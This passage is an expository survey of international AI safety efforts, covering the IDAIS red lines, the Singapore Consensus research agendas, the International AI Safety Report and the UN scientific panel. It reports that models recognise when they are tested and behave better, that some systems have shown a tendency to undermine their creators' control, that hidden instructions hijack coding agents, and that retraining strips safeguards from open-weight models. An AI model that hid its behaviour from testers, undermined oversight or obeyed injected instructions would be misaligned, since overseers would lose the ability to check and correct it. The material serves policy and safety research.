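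Other sessions were closer to UNESCO's own work. On a panel about AI, human values and social norms, April Yoder presented findings from the 2025 AI and Democratic Values Index, and Nathan Walker presented the AI & Human Rights Index, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, announced a full-day governance workshop titled "Who Watches the Watchers?". BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, sent a speaker. The title's question also applies to such firms, since a developer that pays for an audit can switch auditors after a harsh one.

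UNESCO's only certain contribution was the building. The Star names it as joint host with IASEAI, whereas Forbes, Werner and the Jožef Stefan Institute (2026) in Slovenia describe it as an IASEAI conference held at UNESCO's headquarters. "Host" can mean anything from lending a hall to helping choose the speakers. UNESCO also had an indirect link to the conference through Marko Grobelnik, whom the Slovenian institute names as a key contributor. He works with IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices.

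None of this makes the conference a decision of UNESCO's member states. Their General Conference was not in session, and the speakers did not represent governments. This is easy to forget when a participant truthfully reports speaking "at UNESCO". The same is true of the OECD in 2025, although its secretary-general was on the programme. A well-known venue may still help the scientists, since governments keep permanent delegations to UNESCO in Paris and their diplomats can easily attend.

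### Closed talks between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much smaller. Nineteen people signed the statement from the first meeting, and 32 signed the one from the fourth. Four scientists started the series in 2023: Russell, Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum now organises the meetings.

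The meetings in Beijing and Venice followed a similar routine, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The scientists discussed the risks among themselves, worked out a statement, and presented it to invited guests on the second day. The guests were senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing, and policymakers and other experts in Venice, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

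| Dialogue | Dates | Venue | Main subject | Request for research funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | Registration and audits of advanced models | One third of developers' AI research and development (R&D) spending; at least the same proportion from government agencies |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Five red lines | At least one third of the AI R&D budgets of developers and government funders |
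| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safety as a global public good | International funds that grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI R&D |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception by AI systems | Investment in systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Sustained government funding for safety research, with no figure |

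The dates of the Oxford meeting come from ITU. The scientists published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked for red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The statement did not specify where the lines should be.

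### The five red lines and how to enforce them

The Beijing meeting filled this gap five months later with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its first red line, AI systems may copy or improve themselves, or build new systems at least as capable, only with explicit human approval and help. No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

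The deception line protects the others, because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model can hide them. Some lines are harder to apply than others. A tester can check before release whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but whether it has increased its influence "unduly" is a matter of judgement, and the evidence may come only after release. The line on self-improvement also leaves a wide gap. If a company's staff approve and assist while a model helps build a more capable successor, the company complies, however fast the models improve.

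The Beijing statement proposed that countries enforce the red lines by opening their markets only to developers whose home country's rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, added early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before a red line.

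If a red line forbade models that can shut down a power grid unaided, the early warning might be a model that completes half the steps in a simulation. Limited testing would be enough for models below that level. For a model above it, the developer would submit a safety case, which the Venice statement defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, because a model may behave differently once it interacts with many users and other AI systems. These requirements are demanding. Other industries prepare safety cases for machines whose parts engineers understand, but the Venice scientists wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist.

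The Venice statement also called for research into ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI systems, through independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, a government that restrains its own developers has to trust that a rival is doing the same.

According to the scientists, AI systems have since moved closer to the red lines. The Shanghai statement says that some current systems have shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found that the rest of the statement repeated much from earlier dialogues, which had described such risks as largely in the future. The London statement says that some frontier systems can now carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. Neither statement declares that a red line has been crossed, and no body has the authority to do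 so. Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the Shanghai scientists were still asking for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate them.

### A third of the research budget

These scientists' most specific demand is that one third of spending on AI research and development go to safety. A group of 25 prominent experts, including Hinton and Bengio, made the same demand of large companies and public funders in the journal *Science* in 2024, according to CORDIS's *Is the clock ticking on AI*. At about that time, the University of Oxford reported an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. Publications are a poor measure of spending, especially in companies that publish little, but the size of the gap suggests that spending was far below the target.

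Neither the Oxford nor the Beijing statement defines what counts as safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell, and a company could get much closer to one third just by relabelling such work as safety research. The Venice proposal avoids part of this problem because international funds, financed by many governments and philanthropists, would pay researchers who do not depend on the developers they check. The Venice scientists did not say how much each contributor would give.

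The London statement drops the fraction and lists what the money is for. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The scientists recommend that governments help modernise old computer systems and fund research on safeguards that users cannot easily bypass. One research task is to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scientists consider this one of the few protections available for such models, because developers cannot recall them, but they expect it only to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. The list is more useful to a funding agency than a percentage, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether governments have followed it.

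### Speaking early and across a rivalry

Scientists can warn of a risk before their governments agree on a position. Yao, Zhang and other Chinese researchers warned in October 2023 that future AI systems might escape human control. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI was in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it. However, China had already agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control, within days of the Oxford statement.

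Scientists at the London meeting expected that, on current trends, people and groups outside government with "minimal capacity" would gain some state-level means of cyberattack by April 2027. They called for a legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, to set thresholds above which developers must test a model before release and delay it if necessary. Security specialists would get access first so they could fix the weaknesses the model finds.

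Chinese and Western scientists seem to agree on a good deal. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. The Beijing signatories included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Getting these people to sign a joint text would be hard at a meeting where each spoke for a government.

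The dialogues are not entirely separate from governments, though. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed several of the statements, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, helped host the 2025 meeting. These ties give the scientists access to officials but may also influence which subjects they choose. The London statement is about attackers who act without a government's authority, a threat that both Washington and Beijing face. It does not call for states to limit their own use of AI in cyberattacks. The Beijing red lines do not cover mass surveillance, which UNESCO's member states condemned in loose terms in 2021.

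In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that researchers from rival countries can determine which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets. But Dong writes that verification cannot remove politics entirely, because where to set red lines and where test data comes from remain political questions.

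### Who chose the signatories?

Agreement at a small meeting depends heavily on who is invited. The four founders convened the first dialogue, and all of them also sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). A statement by people who already worry about catastrophic risk shows that the worry exists on both sides of the Pacific, but not how common it is among AI researchers in either country. Who signed the statements does not affect whether their factual claims are true, such as whether a model can find a flaw in an operating system.

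IASEAI's conferences draw on a wider group than the dialogues do, and the public can watch at least some of the proceedings. ICT4Peace, which took part in 2025, directed readers to the programme and recordings online. The dialogues publish their statements and signatories but not the arguments behind them, so outsiders cannot see which proposals the group rejected or who conceded. Privacy may have been necessary for Chinese and American company staff to meet.

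The signatures do not bind anyone's employer either. Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement calling on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but it included no way to check whether Zhipu or any other company did so. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. He is one of the founders and gave no example of such a regulation, so the claim needs independent support. A weaker version of it is plausible, because the scientists did present their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by IDAIS's account.

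An association can, however, bind its own members. According to an unofficial summary on the website Stellar Moments, IASEAI's plans for 2026 included limits on lethal autonomous weapons, possibly with a binding principle for members, like the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. If IASEAI adopts such a principle, it will apply to individual engineers without government action. Engineers could easily avoid it, though, because they don't need to be members to build weapons.

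## The Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities

The scientists in the IDAIS dialogues mostly made recommendations to governments and companies. On 26 April 2025, several of them joined about a hundred colleagues in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit, held about ten weeks earlier, had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The participants in Singapore came from 11 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote in *Strengthening global AI safety* that the aim was a "practical, shared research agenda". Singapore published the resulting text on 8 May.

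### How the drafters reached a text

Before the hundred participants met for a day, eight academics, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Ya-Qin Zhang, prepared a consultation draft of what became a technical document of more than 30 pages. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they took proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from more than a dozen existing lists of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. All participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person, and the writers revised it over several rounds. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA.

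The Singapore Consensus used the word "consensus" fairly loosely. The drafters wanted to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and they mention no vote in their account of the process. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded which states objected to which clauses, but the Singapore text contains no such record. Contributors also gave their views as individuals, so a listed name shows that the person took part, but not that they or their employer supported every item.

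Experts can also agree on research priorities more easily than on risks. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that some experts consider a loss of control within the next several years implausible while others consider it likely, but people on both sides can still want better ways of estimating the danger. Researchers also define terms such as "alignment" in incompatible ways, so the document states how it uses the main terms without claiming that its definitions are better than others.

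### Three research areas

The 2025 Singapore Consensus divides safety research into risk assessment, development and control. This division follows the principle of defence in depth, in which one layer of protection may catch what another misses.

Risk assessment is the study of how severe and how likely a harm is. One of its research problems is how to let outsiders test a model when neither side trusts the other. The developer worries that testers will steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while the testers worry that a developer who sees their questions will train the model to answer them. Ideally the test would be double-blind, so that testers could not directly access the weights and the developer could not find out exactly which tests they ran. The Singapore Consensus describes this as technically possible, but researchers still have to determine how much access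 each kind of test needs and then build the infrastructure.

Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it behaves accordingly. One difficult problem in this area is tampering with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further on harmful data, and the Singapore Consensus reported that this could often undo the model's safeguards within dozens of training steps. Researchers need to find safeguards that survive such retraining.

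Control research begins once a system exists. It aims to monitor AI systems, intervene when they behave badly, and track how AI spreads and affects the wider world. Even an off-switch requires research if the system runs on many machines, or if it is driving a car and something else must take over the steering.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can belong to development or control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* described the text as focusing more on oversight than on new models. This is broadly right, though much of the development area concerns building models differently.

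### The 2026 edition

The second meeting took place on the Singaporean island of Sentosa on 18 and 19 May 2026, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. The committee had grown from eight to fourteen members. All eight academics stayed, and the new members included an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report that followed in July. The list of contributors includes employees of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from a US federal agency.

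The largest change to the structure was the addition of a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a single paragraph in the control section in 2025. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience research looks for ways to limit the damage after safeguards fail. For instance, if a model helps someone design a dangerous pathogen, a company that makes DNA to order can still screen the order and refuse it. The area also covers incident reporting, tools for identifying AI agents online, and ways for outside authorities to learn how developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

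The contributors singled out three priorities in light of the previous year's events. One is preventing and withstanding misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. New models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software more than elevenfold. Finding more vulnerabilities helps defenders if they can fix them before attackers exploit them, so the contributors want research on faster repairs as well as harder tests of models' abilities.

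Another priority is the safety of open-weight models, which trailed the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A developer can restrict a closed model as soon as it proves dangerous, but less than a year later people may be able to download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. The third priority is to develop evaluation, alignment and control methods that still work on models that can recognise a test or undermine oversight.

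A separate note for officials sorts the research by policy area. Each area has several priorities, and the table gives one example from each.

| Policy area | Example of a research priority |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Faster repair of vulnerabilities, including in critical infrastructure |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Lasting removal of a model's ability to produce fake nude images of real people |
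| Mental health and consumer protection | Real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as for new medicines |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control and automated oversight | Ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems |

The note is most useful where it distinguishes problems that need more research from those where existing knowledge isn't being applied. On child safety, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacles are limited standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. A government that wants quick results in this area might do better to require existing detection tools than to fund new ones.

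### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition also has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Under the principle of least privilege, the company designs the agent so that it can prepare payments but cannot extend its own access to the company's accounts. Traceable identity means each payment shows which agent made it and on whose authority. For auditability, the company keeps a log of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed.

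In validated deployment, the company starts the agent on small invoices and raises the limit only if the agent meets set criteria. Testers check its adversarial resilience by hiding malicious instructions in a fake invoice. If one agent reads the invoices and another pays them, they also test multi-agent stability by checking whether a misread figure leads to a series of wrong payments.

Once the agent is in use, runtime assurance requires software that checks for abnormal behaviour and restricts the agent when it finds any. Interruptibility requires controls that can stop the agent and reverse its payments, and that the agent cannot disable. The remaining principles are legibility, which requires that staff can understand what the agent is doing, and human oversight, which requires that people continue to supervise it.

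The paper draws these principles from research, developers' documentation, and national and international standards. It counts independent adoption of a practice by several organisations as a sign of convergence. Convergence suggests that a practice is feasible, but companies can converge on practices that do not prevent accidents. The paper calls its findings "exploratory" and notes that the practices for groups of interacting agents and for agents' supply chains are still at the research stage.

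### Evaluation awareness in the two editions

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, which may lead it to behave differently. The 2025 Singapore Consensus mentions this most directly in a paragraph on corrigibility, the study of how to build systems that authorised people can correct or shut down. It notes that a system's behaviour "can vary substantially" depending on whether it infers that it is in a simulation, and that researchers had already observed this. Its section on risk assessment, where testers would look for guidance, warns only in general terms that an evaluation might measure "test-taking artifacts" rather than actual abilities.

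The 2026 edition lists the problem under evaluations. Its entry describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluation awareness "has confounded the validity of some existing evaluation procedures". The problem had become a reason to doubt published test results, and it moved from a theoretical passage to the report's short list of priorities.

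The error can be large. Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly when it does. Testers will then see the shortcut in only 2 per cent of their tests, a fifth of the true rate. If they design more realistic tests and the model recognises only 40 per cent of them, they will see the shortcut in 6 per cent. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but counting how often it mentions being tested gives only a minimum, because it may recognise other tests without saying so.

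Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that reveal a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during tests, and giving independent testers secure access deep enough to detect and counteract a model's awareness that it is being tested. Training a model not to write that it suspects a test could make matters worse, since they also warn that models under such training pressure may learn to disguise their reasoning. It is still unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests, but the problem is urgent regardless, because existing tests have already failed in this way.

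### What rivals can share

Both editions assume that competitors can cooperate on some safety research because accidents and misuse harm all of them. The drafters compare this with aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the argument in more detail and gives a precedent from a much more hostile relationship. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

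Bucknall and colleagues propose asking whether a joint project would make the most advanced AI systems more powerful, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information (including about other technologies), or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these questions to four areas of research and find verification and common protocols better suited to cooperation than the other two.

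The Venice dialogue also called for research on verification. Inspectors can often limit their checks to what the owner has already declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited observation flights to certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre may still learn about its security, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them.

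Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, so they reveal little. A common definition of an AI incident is one example, and the Singapore drafters also list reports of serious incidents as a mutual interest. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for such reporting in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The main danger with protocols is that states and companies may push for standards that favour their own products.

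Shared infrastructure is less suitable for cooperation because a partner could also use computers received for safety research to train dangerous systems. Testing software is safer to share, and the international network of AI safety institutes has used British and Singaporean tools in a joint exercise.

Evaluations are also difficult to share, especially the techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Telling language models to "think step by step" helps evaluators test what they can do, but it also made the models much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks may also require secret knowledge of those networks. Tests for false or biased statements do not have this problem. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in the harder areas, so their questions are more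 useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to cooperate.

The Singapore texts rely on this work but go somewhat further. Both cite it when they list "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest, although Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas. The 2025 drafters cautioned that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The corresponding 2026 passage omits this caution, and the note for officials states that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often comes at "little to no competitive cost". This is plausible for incident reports or for filters that remove bomb-making instructions from training data, but much less so for tests of cyber and biological abilities, which are essential to the contributors' own priority of preventing misuse.

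The agreement between the two works is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore text, co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues. That study leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to future research. Even if sharing a method has no downside, the free-rider problem remains.

### Signatures, rankings and money

Contributors do not speak for their employers, but this matters less for a research agenda than it would for a promise to stop training a model, because readers of an agenda mainly want to know whether competent people consider a problem important and solvable. A better reason for caution is that the contributors were invited and worked in English, as Bengio and colleagues partly acknowledge.

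The lack of ranking is a more serious weakness. The main report of 2026 covers about 20 topics, and the contributors concede that they do not all agree on how to prioritise them. The three priorities narrow the choice less than one might expect, since the report refers readers to three of its four areas for misuse alone. A ministry with money for one programme could not tell from the report whether to fund tests that models cannot recognise or safeguards that survive retraining. Measurement science, model editing and corrigibility had their own entries in 2025 but not in 2026. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether contributors had lost interest in these problems or the writers had only reorganised the text.

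The detailed entries are a better guide to spending than the headline priorities. On open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In one experiment, removing texts about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods that developers apply after training did. A funder could reasonably conclude that filtering training data deserves more money, though researchers do not yet know which other abilities it works for.

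The Singapore Consensus calls for faster public and private investment, but neither edition sets up a fund or names an amount. The Beijing dialogue, by contrast, asked for a third of research budgets.

Bengio and colleagues also write that "developing better methods alone is not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", and that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. Researchers had for years predicted some of the kinds of incident seen in the past year and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not led companies to prevent them. The contributors want governments to require more transparency and reporting from frontier developers, which would also give researchers better evidence. Their agenda includes research into why companies fail to apply existing safeguards, but it excludes policy research, so it offers little help in working out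 which laws or penalties would change companies' behaviour.

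## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The Singapore drafters took many of their research problems from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The United Nations has had its own assessment, by a panel of 40 experts, since July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the two groups rely on much of the same research. But their reports differ a good deal, partly because the UN panel had to cover far more subjects in much less time.

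### Authors, advisers and editions

Bengio's team published an interim version of the Safety Report in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. They soon found that the field was moving too fast for an annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so they published a first "Key Update" in October 2025. According to the second, published in November, the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but nobody could yet tell how well the frameworks worked.

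The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of that panel, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) note in their summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

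The nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers decided what to do with it, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text, so no government could veto any of it and none has formally endorsed it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. These companies know their own systems best but have a commercial interest in how the writers describe the risks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

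The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement the new UN panel and thought a careful review of the evidence would help most where uncertainty was greatest.

### What the Safety Report finds, and where evidence runs out

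The Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and society-wide effects. The evidence is best for misuse that has already happened. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and state-linked attackers use it in cyber operations. Yet Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe most of these harms are, which makes it hard for governments to tell whether they are growing faster than the use of AI.

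In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such abilities. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. Researchers still do not know how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining the materials, would hinder such a person.

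Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. A national average might not show this decline, because employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

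Many of these uncertainties come from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Models that answered expert-level science questions in 2025 still lost track of their progress on long tasks. Tests of AI agents were few and followed no common standard. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Developers also have reasons to withhold important information.

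Bengio and colleagues say that researchers lack both detailed models of how loss of control might happen and estimates of how uncertain those models are. It is also hard to determine how capable a system must be before it is dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures. Even agreed thresholds might not work well, because several abilities can interact in ways that nobody yet understands.

Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rapid progress makes waiting riskier. According to the Safety Report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need, has doubled every seven months since 2019. If that rate holds, by the time a two-year study is published, agents will be able to complete tasks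 about 11 times as long as those the studied systems could. With a doubling time of four months, the fastest rate that the UN panel mentions, the tasks would be 64 times as long.

### How the UN panel came about

General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, requires the panel to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel may also issue thematic briefs. Its remit excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons. The panel also considers the military side of chemical and biological misuse outside its remit.

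The Secretary-General proposed 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from all of the UN's regional groups, and China, Germany and the United States have two each, more than any other country. The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

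The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report shows some signs of haste. The executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the economy chapter compares them with those in 1940, and the bibliography lists the 2026 Safety Report twice under different numbers. Neither error affects a major finding. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to endorse every point.

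The panel reaches its conclusions independently of governments but relies on outside support. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or in-kind help. UN agencies supplied nine rapporteurs, three of them from UNESCO, which therefore plays a small part in a scientific assessment in addition to doing its own work on ethics.

### The seven themes of the Preliminary Report

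Under its first theme, the state of AI science, the panel describes a shift from models that answer questions to agents that act. An index combining about 40 tests rose 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that.

In science, health, education and agriculture, the panel finds the clearest benefits in tools built for one task and adapted to local conditions. It describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring program that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but the tutoring program reduced this harm.

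Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. Cautious estimates put its contribution to productivity at less than 1 per cent over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while workers' share of income falls from around 60 per cent towards zero. The panel considers the distribution of gains the main open question, since even very fast growth could leave most workers worse off.

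On the theme of security and the environment, the panel reports that attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read. The panel also expects demand for energy, water and critical minerals to grow, but finds no standard way to measure that demand across an AI system's whole life.

On human rights, information and democracy, the panel reports that further training can make a language model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that false claims are as persuasive as true ones. It concludes that governments should pay more attention to how developers design systems that target and amplify content than to individual outputs.

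On culture, autonomy and child safety, the panel warns that AI companions can encourage dependence and that chatbots have responded harmfully to people in crisis. AI systems also perform much worse in most languages than in English. In Tigrinya, which several million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The last theme is management and governance. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but finds that most operate at the corporate level and few measure whether they work. The themes as a whole are closer to UNESCO's broad idea of AI ethics than to the technical agenda of the Singapore Consensus.

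### Do safeguards lag behind capabilities?

The central warning on the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report gives several reasons. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests or may detect that they are being tested. Agents are even harder to test because they use tools over long periods and interact with other agents in ways that tests of a single agent can miss.

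Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Once scores approach the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, and evaluators have to build a new test, often at greater cost.

An index measures how fast capabilities improve each year, but safeguards have no equivalent. The panel's conclusion about how the two compare is therefore a judgement based on many separate weaknesses rather than a measured difference between trends. The judgement is reasonable, but safeguards may be improving quickly in some areas, and a regulator would need to know which.

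The panel cites the Safety Report and adopts its idea of the evidence dilemma, but calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable". It proposes tests in which models carry out realistic tasks, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. Monitoring could include incident reports and anonymised data on how people use AI. It would help a government act early and correct its mistakes, but it works poorly for models that people download and run where the developer can't observe them.

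### Research gaps and the 2027 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Two concern the economy: whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across a whole country, and what will happen to jobs. Another is biological and chemical misuse by private groups. Studies suggest that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but the size of the risk is still unclear. The other four are AI's environmental effects, its global supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the long-term effects on individuals and societies.

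Most of these questions call for economists, social scientists and statisticians. The list omits loss of control, although elsewhere in the report the panel describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem. A funding agency that used only this list would overlook much of the technical research that the Singapore contributors wanted, but it would find the question of which policies work, which the Singapore agenda excludes.

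The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised in its press release to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The report would draw on wider consultation with outside experts and go beyond the gaps to examine AI's likely paths, tensions and opportunities. The panel also planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. By late November 2026, it had published two briefs, one on loss of control and one on what countries need to benefit from AI.

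The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* finds that countries need not build frontier models to benefit from AI. It recommends no single route, but notes that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Countries can check for this with test questions written by native speakers, which is much more realistic for a small country than training a large model.

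### Two accounts of loss of control

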